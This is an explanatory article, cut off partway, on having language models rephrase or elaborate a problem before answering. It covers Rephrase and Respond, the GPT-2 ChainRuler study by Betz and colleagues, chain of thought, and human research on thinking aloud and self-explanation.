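# Problem elaboration by language models: having a model expand its own task description before answering

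## What does it mean for a model to elaborate its own problem?

Problem elaboration is a technique meant to improve a language model's answers. The model first writes a text about the problem, then answers with both the problem and that text as input. The text may restate the problem, break it up, strip it down or add background. People do something similar when they think aloud about a hard problem. By 2020 researchers had tried forms of the technique on commonsense questions, and a 2021 study tested it on logical deduction with GPT-2, a small model by present standards. Models trained to reason at length now often restate a problem without being asked.

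Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the procedure with a coin puzzle in *Rephrase and Respond*. A coin starts heads up, two people each flip it once, and the question is whether it is still heads up. They gave this puzzle to OpenAI's GPT-4, with a note that to flip means to reverse, and asked for a yes or no answer. GPT-4 answered no, which is wrong because two reversals cancel out. They then gave it the same puzzle with an added instruction to rephrase and expand the question before responding. This time GPT-4 wrote that the coin started heads up, that the first flip reversed it and that the second reversed it again, and it answered yes. The added instruction contained no new information about the coin.

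The name comes from *Thinking Aloud* (2021), a GPT-2 study in which Betz, Richardson and Voigt wrote of "dynamic problem elaboration" because "thinking aloud" seemed to them to presuppose a mind. "Dynamic" means that the model writes new text for each problem. In their study, the same model wrote the elaboration and gave the answer, which makes the elaboration self-elicited.

### Context, elaboration, answer

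A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes this loop in detail. Whatever the model writes therefore becomes part of its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces the next token. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so an elaboration can affect the answer only by being part of that context.

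A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and it can ask the model to write something before the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the problem and an instruction. A few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples, and the model tends to imitate their form. Betz and colleagues used both kinds. In one condition the prompt just ended with "Explain!", and in others it began with two sample problems, each with an example elaboration.

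Let *c* stand for the context (the problem and any instructions that come with it), *e* for the elaboration and *a* for the answer. The expression p(a|c) is the probability that the model assigns to *a* given *c*. Direct answering uses only p(a|c). With elaboration, the model first draws *e* from p(e|c) and then answers from p(a|c,e). Betz and colleagues computed p(a|c,e) for each of three candidate answers and chose the answer with the highest probability, instead of having the model write one.

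Since the model could have written many different elaborations, the overall chance of an answer is an average over them, with each elaboration weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

P(a|c) = Σₑ p(e|c) · p(a|c,e)

Here p(a|c), with a small p, is the probability that the answer follows the problem immediately, while the sum on the right-hand side is the probability that it follows after some elaboration. The model computes the two from different inputs, and nothing in its construction makes them equal, so the law of total probability does not reduce the sum to p(a|c). *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and also keeps separate symbols for the two quantities.

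To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a model that answers directly gets a certain problem right 30% of the time, and that a good elaboration raises this to 90% while a bad one lowers it to 10%. If 60% of the model's elaborations are good, its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, nearly double the direct figure. If only 20% are good, the average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is worse than answering directly. With these numbers, the break-even point is one good elaboration in four. So even when good elaborations exist and the model can use them, elaborating helps only if the model writes them often enough.

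Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because it runs over every text the model might write. An ordinary run draws a single elaboration and answers from that. Majority voting samples several elaborations, answers from each and returns the most frequent answer. This comes closer to the average but takes several times as much computation. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives a general condition for when elaborating first is worthwhile: p(a|c) should be harder to model than either p(e|c) or p(a|c,e), so that a hard inference becomes a chain of easier ones.

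### What goes into an elaboration

Most of what models write about a problem falls under five operations, and a single elaboration often combines several.

- Restating the problem in other words. Where a question asked whether Abraham Lincoln was born in an "even month", GPT-4 rewrote this as a month with an even number, counting January as 1 and December as 12.
- Splitting it into parts. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Look Before You Leap*, had models cut word problems into short segments and explain or rephrase each one.
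- Removing distractors, that is, statements that are irrelevant to the answer or point to a wrong one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, include a light form of this, in which the rewrite drops the story around a problem and keeps its facts.
- Making implied conditions explicit. One question in the *Rephrase and Respond* experiments gives yesterday's date as 30 April 2021 and asks for tomorrow's. GPT-4's version adds that 30 April is the last day of the month, and the answer turns on that.
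- Recalling relevant knowledge. In a method known as self-talk, which *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2021) describes, the model completes openings such as "What happens if" into full questions and answers them. It then returns to the original problem with those answers in its context.

Any of these can also introduce errors into the problem. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, interpreted "even month" as a month with an even number of days. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, changed "yesterday was April 30" to "today is April 30", which shifts the correct answer by a day. An elaboration's fidelity is how well it keeps the facts, conditions and goal of the original problem.

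Zhang and colleagues give the most explicit standard for rewriting a problem. They call a rewrite "legal" if it preserves the meaning, constraints, goal, set of correct answers and required answer format, and reveals no part of the solution. This is fairly easy for people to judge, though not trivial. Two annotators who independently labelled 240 rewrites agreed on 95% of them, and on 91% of those that removed detail.

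### Neighbouring methods

The technique most similar to elaboration is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before giving its answer. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with a model asked for the average of 2, 4 and 9. The model gives 6 when it answers directly, and 7 when the prompt contains a similar question with only its answer. When the example in the prompt also includes worked steps, the model adds the numbers, divides 15 by 3 and gets 5. The zero-shot version replaces the example with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step." In principle, an elaboration is about the problem, while a chain of thought is about how to reach the answer.

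Elaboration and chain of thought can therefore work together. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Bobby has 5 fewer than 3 times as many video games as Brian, who had 20 but lost 5 right before the comparison. Using chain of thought alone, the model ignored the lost games and computed 3 × 20 − 5 = 55. When the model first went through the problem in segments, its chain of thought started from 15 games and reached the correct answer, 40. The elaboration still contained a mistake, because it used the letter B for both boys and so included the equation B = 3B − 5, which would give Bobby 2.5 games.

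In practice, the line between elaborating a problem and solving it is blurred. GPT-4's "rephrasing" of the coin puzzle followed the coin through both flips, which already solved the puzzle. Liao and colleagues sorted 200 of their elaborations by hand and found that about 10.5% contained sub-questions, planning instructions or pieces of reasoning, mostly where the problem included instructions or answer options. Zhang and colleagues draw a stricter line by letting a rewrite list a problem's sub-goals but not the answers to them, a rule the coin rephrasing would probably fail. They also point out that earlier methods usually had the model rewrite the problem in the same prompt that asked it to solve it. For those methods, some of the gain credited to elaboration may come from chain of thought.

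Least-to-most prompting is a borderline case. The model breaks a question into simpler ones and answers them in order, with each answer added to the context for the next. To find how long a study lasted, for instance, it first finds when the study began and ended. The list of sub-questions is elaboration by the definition used here, but the answers to them are already steps towards the solution.

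Like problem elaboration, retrieval adds text to the context before the model answers, but that text comes from outside the model, typically from a document search. It can include facts the model never learned, whereas the model's own elaboration can only bring out information it already contains or what the problem implies. Betz and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which retrieved passages raised accuracy by 10% to 40%, depending on the task, while passages generated by a language model made accuracy lower than it was with no added text.

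Unlike elaboration, which comes before any answer, self-correction starts from a draft answer. Xiao and Zhu describe it as a loop in which the model produces an output, receives feedback on it (often from itself) and revises it. The model therefore has the draft in its context when it revises, including any mistakes.

Prompt optimisation also changes the wording of a request, but its goal is one template that works across many problems. The usual procedure is to generate candidate templates, score them, often by the accuracy of the resulting answers, and repeat. Deng and colleagues note that doing this for every question would take a lot of computation. Elaboration needs no scores and produces text for one problem only. Liao and colleagues combined the two methods. They chose their instruction for elaborating by testing candidates on 200 training problems, and the model then wrote a new elaboration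 for each problem.

### One prompt or two steps

In a one-prompt design, such as Deng and colleagues' instruction "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond", the model writes the elaboration *e* and the answer *a* in one continuous output. In a two-step design, the first prompt requests only the elaboration. A program then combines the original question and the elaboration into a second prompt that requests the answer. This requires an extra call to the model, but it lets a person or a program read the elaboration and check or discard it before the model answers. A different model can also write the elaboration, as when Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase questions for Vicuna-13B to answer, but the elaboration is then no longer self-elicited.

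Two-step designs differ in what happens to the original wording. Deng and colleagues keep it next to the rephrased version, so the model answers from p(a|c,e) and can in principle fall back on *c* where *e* has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues mostly put the rewrite in place of the original, which makes it p(a|e), and a condition that the rewrite drops is then gone for good. (Their decompositions are an exception, since these carry the original task along with the list of sub-goals.)

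The choice between one prompt and two steps also affects how much the model reasons before it answers. Deng and colleagues print both versions for the question of whether Barack Obama was born on an "even day". In the one-prompt run, GPT-4 restated the question, gave the date, 4 August 1961, and concluded that the day was even. In the two-step run, its context included a clear rephrasing that asked about a day of the month that is an even number, but it still opened with "No" before giving the same date. Each token can depend only on earlier tokens, so the date came too late to affect that "No". One pair of outputs proves little, but it suggests that part of the gain from a one-prompt design comes from letting the model reason before it answers, not from the new wording.

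## Does thinking aloud help people?

People who say their thoughts as they come do about as well on most tasks as people who work in silence, but people who have to explain their thinking often do better. The GPT-2 study modeled problem elaboration on people thinking aloud, which it described as an effective strategy for hard problems. However, a prompt such as "Explain!" is closer to asking someone to explain their thinking.

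### The think-aloud method

In a think-aloud study, an experimenter asks someone to say whatever goes through their mind as they work on a problem. The transcript serves as evidence of how they reached their answer, but only if talking doesn't change how they think. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that it doesn't, unless the instructions ask for information the person would not otherwise have attended to.

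They distinguished three levels of speech. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, people put into words thoughts held in another form, such as images. At Level 3, people have to select, infer or generate something to say, as when a driver must report every traffic hazard or a puzzle solver must give a reason for each move. On this account, only Level 3 should change the course of thought.

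People need practice to stay below Level 3, because many of them, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, therefore recommend a warm-up such as multiplying 24 by 36 mentally. Someone doing this might mutter "carry the 2", then "one forty four" (24 × 6) and "seven twenty" (24 × 30), which add up to the answer. It is fine that a listener would struggle to follow this. To explain the calculation, the speaker would have to spell out each thought and check that it made sense to someone else. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies that are easier to communicate.

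### Speaking and explaining compared

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) compared people who spoke as they worked with people who worked silently, in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03), but people told to describe or explain their thoughts performed better. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, report the same difference but note an exception in one study, where older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns. Younger adults showed no such gain, the older adults did not improve on three other tasks, and nobody has explained this pattern.

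Ericsson helped write both the theory and the meta-analysis, so a large test by other researchers is useful. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A control group of 60 played without being told to think aloud. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group was also slower, taking 125 seconds per problem against 118. Mostly the same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not change how people approached the task.

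Cognitive scientists had largely given up the think-aloud method, mainly because coding transcripts by hand takes so long. Wurgaft and colleagues had language models turn each transcript into a graph of the steps the person tried. The 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours to code at the pace of their human coders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, coded them in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

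These graphs suggest that when nobody asks people to explain, they mostly talk through one operation after another. Only 9% of the trials contained a subgoal, such as looking for two numbers that multiply to 24. A model told to elaborate is supposed to state subgoals much more often, so ordinary thinking aloud is a poor match for elaboration.

### What explaining adds

In an early and often-cited experiment, Gagné and Smith (1962) found that explaining moves aloud helped people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. As Jäkel and Schreiber (2013) describe it in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, people practised on easy versions and then took a test on hard ones. The 14 people who had to give a reason for each move played almost perfectly on the test. The other 14 did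 so much worse that they probably never understood the principle. Gagné and Smith could only suggest that speaking "somehow forced" people to think.

Berry (1983) found a similar effect with the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. People usually do better when the rule is about concrete things than when it is about letters and numbers, but practice on the concrete version seldom helps with the abstract one. Transfer to the abstract version was 90% among people who had to explain their reasoning and 27% among those who did not.

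Researchers have also studied whether people benefit from explaining things to themselves, which they call self-explanation. Chi and colleagues (1989) recorded students as they studied worked examples. The better problem solvers explained more of the material to themselves and more often noticed when they didn't understand something. This could just mean that good students explain more, not that explaining helps, so Chi and colleagues (1994) ran an experiment. They had 14 eighth-graders explain each line of a text on the circulatory system to themselves, while 10 others read the text twice. The explainers' understanding improved more. The study was small, but the second reading partly controlled for the extra time that explaining takes.

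In a later Tower of Hanoi experiment, Berardi-Coletta and colleagues (1995) had people consider questions such as how they were choosing the next disc and how they knew a move was good. According to Jäkel and Schreiber, performance improved even when people never answered aloud. Those who did speak talked more about planning, subgoals and errors than the control groups did. The questions seem to have helped by directing people's attention to their own strategy, whether or not they answered aloud.

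These findings don't apply straightforwardly to language models. Gagné and Smith, Berry, and Chi and colleagues measured what people had learned from explaining, often by testing them on later and different problems. A model's elaboration leaves its parameters unchanged and has to help with the problem it describes.

### Restating the problem

The closest human counterpart to elaboration is probably the advice of the mathematician George Pólya. *How to Solve It* (1945) tells students to understand a problem before they plan a solution, by asking what is unknown, what the data are and what condition links them. If they get stuck, they should restate the problem. Pólya's advice was a teacher's and wasn't based on experiments, but psychologists later showed how much the form of a problem can matter.

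Hayes and Simon (1977) studied problem isomorphs, which are problems with the same underlying structure but different stories. They recast the Tower of Hanoi as puzzles about monsters holding globes. In some versions the monsters pass globes to one another, and in others they change the sizes of the globes they hold. Each move in one kind corresponds to a move in the other, yet people took about twice as long to solve the size-changing puzzles. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) found that some isomorphs took, on average, 16 times as long to solve as others. They traced much of the difficulty to the rules, which in the hard versions were harder to learn and took up more working memory.

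So rewording a problem without adding information can make it far easier for a person. But the experimenters wrote these versions, so their results don't show whether someone stuck on a hard version would find the easy one if told to restate the puzzle. Someone who starts with the easy version could also restate it into a harder one.

### When words get in the way

Putting things into words can also do harm. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a film of a bank robbery and had some of them write a description of the robber. Those people later picked him out of a line-up about 25% less often than people who had done an unrelated writing task. Later studies of this effect, called verbal overshadowing, have generally found it to be smaller. The usual explanation is that recognising a face depends on how its features are arranged, while a description lists them one by one. Explaining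 one's reasoning has also made some insight problems, whose solutions tend to come all at once, harder to solve. The findings on insight problems are mixed, and Jäkel and Schreiber consider the harm small compared with the gains from explanation elsewhere.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six tasks that people do worse at when they think in words, and compared direct answering with chain of thought. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. It includes only one of the three datasets for the logic task, and only the apartment sets in which the best option stood out most.

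| Task | Likely reason that words hurt people | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings fit a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to verbalise | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Descriptions single out features | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explanations favour simple rules | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Explaining it away hides the conflict | 53.2% | 93.9% |
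| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Imagined movement works better | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | There are too many facts to remember | 80% | 87% |

Chain of thought clearly hurt performance on the first three tasks. The paper's headline figure is a drop of 36.3 percentage points on the grammar task, but it compares GPT-4o answering directly with a different model, o1-preview, whose built-in reasoning the researchers could not switch off. The 23-point drop within GPT-4o is cleaner evidence. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on the grammar task with and without chain of thought.

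The label-learning task shows most clearly what went wrong. A model saw ten vehicles repeatedly, guessed a label for each and received feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. Answering directly, GPT-4o got all ten right by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it was still at about eight after fifteen passes, the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions, even though the right answers were in its context the whole time. When the prompt told it firmly to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as direct answering, so the harm came from what the model reasoned about.

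On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues point to differences between models and people. Models are trained on a great deal of formal logic, lack the bodily experience that helps people imagine tilting a cup, and can refer back to every fact about an apartment. The researchers had therefore expected chain of thought to be less likely to do harm on these tasks, but they acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed the effect. Studies of people still helped them find failures. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering, and no sample showed as large an average drop as their six tasks.

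Related failures have since appeared in reasoning models. In an artificial-language experiment in *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini compared each new sentence with earlier examples and rejected anything that was not an exact match, whereas GPT-4o learned part of the word order. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with more errors on tasks about what other people know and believe. This could simply reflect harder questions, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem. On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out someone's social intent but hurt on some questions involving trick wording or everyday physics.

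### What is left of the analogy

The finding that simply thinking aloud doesn't help people is weaker evidence against elaboration than it seems, because the comparison groups differ. Silent participants in a think-aloud study still think, for about two minutes per problem in the Game of 24, whereas a model that answers directly writes no intermediate steps. Writing may therefore help a model by letting it do some of the reasoning that people do silently.

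Only the part of the analogy about explanation and representation has evidence behind it. People do better when a task makes them give reasons and check their strategy, or when the problem is presented in an easier form, and they can do at least some of this silently. If models resemble people in this respect, the benefit of an elaboration should depend on what it draws attention to, and a long elaboration that focuses on the wrong feature could be worse than none.

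## What did the first experiment find?

Elaborating a problem made GPT-2 better at some logic puzzles and worse at others. Betz and colleagues attribute both effects to a shortcut in which the model mostly chose the answer that a puzzle's rules named most often as an outcome, instead of working through the rules. An elaboration helped when it added mentions of the right answer.

### The ChainRuler task

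The puzzles came from ChainRuler, an artificial dataset that Betz and colleagues built for the study. Each puzzle states a fact about a person and a chain of if-then rules that leads from this fact to a conclusion. It also contains distractors, which are extra rules that the proof doesn't need. The "then" part of a distractor is always the conclusion's key word or its opposite, with or without a "not". The statements appear in random order.

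In one puzzle, Jill is green, anyone green is loud, and anyone loud is guilty. The only distractor is the rule that anyone empty is innocent. The model has to choose whether Jill is guilty, not guilty, or innocent. The rules imply that she is guilty. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The puzzles vary in the number of distractors and in depth, the number of rules in the chain (two for Jill). Some also require contraposition, or using a rule backwards. In one, Lily is blue, anyone blue is careful, anyone careful is loud, and anyone who is not generous is not loud. Since Lily is loud, she must be generous. The two distractors are that people in need of money are not generous and that guilty people are not generous.

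Because the distractors' "then" parts are random, some name the right answer by chance. Betz and colleagues therefore also counted "effective distraction", the number of distractors that name a wrong answer. This number is one for Jill and two for Lily.

### Six ways to get an elaboration

They used the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and did not train it any further. It wrote elaborations in six ways.

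- **Free:** The prompt gives the puzzle, asks which of the three answers follows and ends with "Explain!" The first four sentences that the model writes are the elaboration.
- **Few-shot IC (intermediate conclusions):** Two solved puzzles come before the same prompt. Their sample elaborations go from the fact through each intermediate conclusion to the final one.
- **Few-shot PC (proof chain):** The sample elaborations give the fact, the rules in the right order and the final conclusion.
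- **Few-shot PCIC:** The sample elaborations alternate between the rules and the conclusions that follow from them.
- **Structured:** The prompt ends with the start of a sentence, such as "Therefore, Loretta". The model continues it four separate times, and a program joins the first sentence from each attempt.
- **Recursive:** The model continues the same opening with one sentence. A program adds this sentence to the context and asks for another, until there are four.

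The methods also differed in how the program picked tokens. For free and structured elaborations, it drew at random from the most probable tokens. For the other four methods, it used beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. A difference in results between structured and recursive elaboration, for example, could therefore come partly from this.

For comparison, Betz and colleagues tested the model with no elaboration and with four kinds of text that a program assembled. Two were simple baselines, one repeating a randomly chosen answer four times and the other listing four random statements from the puzzle. The other two were oracles, meaning that producing them required the solution. One listed the correct intermediate conclusions (for Jill, only that she is loud), and the other repeated the correct final answer four times.

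### From elaboration to answer

The table describes what GPT-2 wrote about Jill. It also shows how often "guilty" and "innocent" appear in the puzzle and elaboration combined, excluding uses directly after "not".

| Method | Elaboration | "Guilty" | "Innocent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 1 |
| Free | Asks how innocent and guilty differ, then notes that a guilty person is not innocent | 3 | 2 |
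| Few-shot IC | Jumps from green to innocent and repeats the conclusion | 1 | 3 |
| Few-shot PC | Gives both rules in order and concludes that Jill is guilty | 3 | 1 |
| Few-shot PCIC | Correctly infers that Jill is loud, but then changes the next rule and concludes that she is innocent | 1 | 3 |
| Structured | Repeats four times that Jill is guilty | 5 | 1 |
| Recursive | Repeats four times that Jill is guilty | 5 | 1 |

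The predicted answer was the candidate with the highest p(a|c,e), where *c* is the puzzle and *e* the elaboration. Betz and colleagues also wanted to know how strongly the model favoured the right answer. For this they compared the right answer *a* only with its negation ¬*a*:

score(a) = p(a|c,e) / [p(a|c,e) + p(¬a|c,e)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after one of these elaborations GPT-2 gives "Jill is guilty" a probability of 0.03, "Jill is not guilty" 0.01 and "Jill is innocent" 0.02. The program picks "guilty", which is correct, and the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75.

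### The shortcut

Without elaboration, GPT-2's answers seemed to depend only on how often each option appeared in the "then" parts of the rules. GPT-2 was very accurate when many distractors contained the right answer, but did much worse than random guessing when many contained a wrong one.

Lily's puzzle shows why contraposition was especially hard. The right answer, "generous", never appears in a "then" part, while "not generous" appears there twice, so counting gives the wrong answer. Counting would fail even without the distractors, because the chain mentions generosity only in an "if" part.

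As a further check, Betz and colleagues replaced the "if" parts of all the rules with unrelated or nonsensical statements. This left no chain to follow, so a model that reasoned from the rules should have done worse, but GPT-2's performance did not change.

### Where elaboration helped

Elaboration helped most where the shortcut misled the model. On puzzles where GPT-2 did worse than chance, such as those with more than three effective distractors, accuracy rose by up to 9 percentage points. It also rose by up to 6 points on some puzzles GPT-2 already handled fairly well, such as those with two effective distractors and no contraposition. But where the shortcut worked, especially with no effective distractors and no contraposition, even the best elaborations lowered accuracy.

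These figures use the best of the six methods for each kind of puzzle, which Betz and colleagues could identify only after seeing the results. A user could not choose this way, because counting the effective distractors requires knowing the right answer. The 9-point gain is therefore closer to an oracle result than to the gain from any one method.

Recursive elaboration usually did best on puzzles without contraposition, but few-shot methods did better when depth and effective distraction were both very high. On puzzles with contraposition, few-shot IC did best when there were few effective distractors, or when there were many but the chain was short. The methods with proof chains did best on long chains with many effective distractors, and structured or recursive elaboration did best on the rest of these puzzles.

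Betz and colleagues present better performance as their main result, but they do not name any method that beat direct answering across all puzzles. They describe few-shot IC as poor overall. They report that few-shot PC overtook direct answering when they excluded puzzles whose fact contained "not", which implies that it was not ahead on the full set. An overall average would also depend on the mix of puzzles, because elaboration would look worse on a set with more puzzles where the shortcut worked.

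### Did GPT-2 start to reason?

An elaboration could have made GPT-2 replace the shortcut with a better strategy, or it could have changed the context so that the shortcut led to the right answer more often. To find out which, Betz and colleagues defined a puzzle's "total epistemic luck" as the number of times the right answer's key word appears in the puzzle and the elaboration together, not counting occurrences after "not". For Jill, this number is in the "guilty" column of the table.

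Without elaboration, the average score of the right answer rose almost linearly with luck, from 0.25 when luck was zero to over 0.8 when it was six. After an elaboration, the scores rose with luck in much the same way, and slightly more steeply for structured and recursive elaborations. This link should have weakened if elaboration had led GPT-2 to reason, so the model apparently kept using the shortcut. Betz and colleagues conclude that "the final prediction remains 'stupid'" and that any reasoning happens while the model writes the elaboration.

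The sizes roughly fit this explanation. Depending on the method, elaboration raised luck by an average of 0.35 to 0.7 mentions. Each mention went with a rise of about 0.09 in the score, so the extra mentions would add about 0.03 to 0.06. But the luck measure doesn't count added mentions of wrong answers, such as the two extra uses of "innocent" in Jill's few-shot IC elaboration, so a method can raise average luck without raising accuracy.

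The oracle results also support the explanation that GPT-2 counts words rather than reasoning from the text. On most puzzles without contraposition, recursive elaborations helped more than a list of correct intermediate conclusions did. A conclusion such as "Jill is loud" is the step a reasoning model would need, but it would give little help to a model that counts words, because it doesn't mention guilt. Repeating the right answer four times worked much better and raised accuracy above 80%.

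How much reasoning went into the elaborations is less clear. If GPT-2 had written them using only the same shortcut, they would have repeated its mistakes, so the gains on misleading puzzles suggest it did something else too. But some of those gains could have come from noise, because an elaboration that supports an answer at random is right a third of the time, which is an improvement wherever GPT-2 does worse than that. The 6-point gains are better evidence, because GPT-2 already did fairly well on those puzzles and random elaborations would have pulled it back towards chance.

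### Elaborations that stay close to the problem

Accuracy also depended on how closely an elaboration matched the puzzle. Betz and colleagues used a small language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how similar two texts were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The researchers called each elaboration's similarity to the right answer "verisimilitude", its similarity to the question with its three options "pertinence", and its similarity to the puzzle's facts and rules "faithfulness". Faithfulness scores are a rough measure of fidelity. They can stay high when an elaboration loses a condition, because dropping a "not" may change the elaboration's vector very little even though it reverses the meaning.

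On puzzles without contraposition, more faithful elaborations led to more correct answers. The most faithful 7% of recursive elaborations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with no elaboration, and the most faithful 7% of structured ones raised it by 16. Faithfulness helped much less with free and few-shot elaborations. Betz and colleagues suggest that these can resemble a puzzle in ways that don't help, such as repeating the question or copying the form of its rules. Structured and recursive elaborations consist of statements about the person in the puzzle, so the ones that resemble the puzzle are more likely to be relevant.

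The study's best-known result, the 24-point figure, is a correlation within a small, selected group. Betz and colleagues did not vary faithfulness while keeping the puzzle the same, so GPT-2 may have written more faithful elaborations for puzzles it would have done better on anyway. A stronger test would have the model write many elaborations for each puzzle and answer from the most faithful one. The study did not include this test, though it is possible because measuring faithfulness does not require the right answer.

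Faithfulness seemed to make no difference with contraposition. Betz and colleagues then checked the data by hand and found that faithful elaborations did help there too, but that the similarity measure had failed to detect them. They give no figures for this check.

They also used a logistic regression, which models the probability of a right answer, to estimate how much of the variation in accuracy these measures explained. Depth and effective distraction alone explained 2.7% of it. Adding verisimilitude, pertinence and faithfulness raised this to 9.8%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Fidelity accounts for only part of the increase, since verisimilitude measures how closely the elaboration resembles the right answer.

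### Negation and repetition

Few-shot examples strongly influenced the form of what GPT-2 wrote. After seeing proof chains, it wrote text that closely resembled proof chains, but being closer to the correct chain did not make its answers more accurate. With few-shot IC, its answers were better when its text was closer to the correct proof chain, but it mostly failed to find the right conclusions.

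Negation was part of the problem. On puzzles without contraposition, excluding those whose fact contained "not" raised accuracy by 5.0 points for few-shot PC and 4.4 for few-shot PCIC, but by only 1.2 for direct answering. Even the oracle that repeats the right answer gained 3.0 points, so GPT-2 seems to have had trouble using good text as well as writing it. On puzzles with contraposition, the same exclusion lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for few-shot PC and 2.7 for direct answering, so negation in the fact cannot be the whole problem.

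About half of the recursive elaborations were a single sentence repeated four times. Recursive elaborations worked better when they were less repetitive. After each sentence, the model could either infer something new from it or repeat it, and Betz and colleagues take repetition as a sign that the model had failed to infer the next step.

Structured elaborations, however, worked better when they were repetitive. Their four sentences come from separate attempts, so agreement suggests that the model was confident. This resembles majority voting, except that all four sentences go into the context and the shortcut takes the place of a vote count.

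### The study's place in later research

Betz and colleagues posted the study on 24 March 2021, the year before chain-of-thought prompting became widely known. At the time it was unclear whether a model could benefit from its own text. *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020) had found substantial gains on four of six commonsense benchmarks. But *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) describes an experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics, using a mix of full solutions and bare final answers. The model was right less often when they asked for a full solution than when they asked only for the answer.

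Larger models showed much larger gains. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The same study found that chain of thought did not help the small models it tested, which included GPT-2. This is compatible with the ChainRuler results, since the tasks were different and Betz and colleagues' GPT-2 only had to rank three ready-made answers. But a study of one small model on one artificial task is a poor guide to how much elaboration helps larger models, or whether they use it in the same way.

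Later papers on closely related methods have not always credited the GPT-2 study. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* discusses self-talk and a 2021 prompt for GPT-3 as earlier zero-shot methods, but does not cite Betz and colleagues. In *DREAM* ("Dynamically wRitten ElAborations to iMprove question-answering"), Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2021) trained a model to describe the people and motives in a situation, and gave these descriptions to a second model that answered questions about it. Their review of related work credits self-talk and chain of thought, among others, but not the GPT-2 study, even though *DREAM* came from the Allen Institute for AI, where Richardson also worked.

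In May 2022, Betz and colleagues added a note to their project page about Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They wrote that PaLM had the skill they had been testing for, because it could produce sensible chains of thought and use them to answer more accurately. In June, they pointed out in a second note that *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* had shown the same ability without solved examples in the prompt.

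They had also suggested in the original paper that models might "learn to think aloud". They proposed, among other things, having a model write free elaborations, training it on those that improved its answers most, and repeating the process with the improved model. In 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced a similar loop for chains of thought in *STaR*, in which a model learns from its own written reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer.

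## What happens when a model rewrites the question before answering?

Rewriting a question can make a model much more accurate if the model would otherwise answer without reasoning in steps, or if the question contains something misleading. When the model already reasons in steps and the question is clear, the gain is usually small. Researchers introduced four such methods between September 2023 and February 2024, with headline gains of roughly 5 to 25 percentage points. Two groups tested one of these methods on newer models in 2025 and found that it changed average scores by less than a point compared with asking directly.

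### Clearing up ambiguity

Deng and colleagues started from questions such as whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. GPT-4 could recall that she was born in August but might then call August an odd month. Allen-Zhu and Li, who had asked GPT-4 such questions earlier, concluded that it needed to reason in steps to use facts it could recall. Deng and colleagues instead looked at how GPT-4 explained its answers and found that it often read the question differently from how a person would. It sometimes took an even month to mean one with an even number of days, which makes August odd because it has 31.

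Their method, Rephrase and Respond, prompts the model to settle such ambiguities itself, in one step or two. In the two-step form, the second prompt instructs the model to use its answer to the rephrased question to answer the original.

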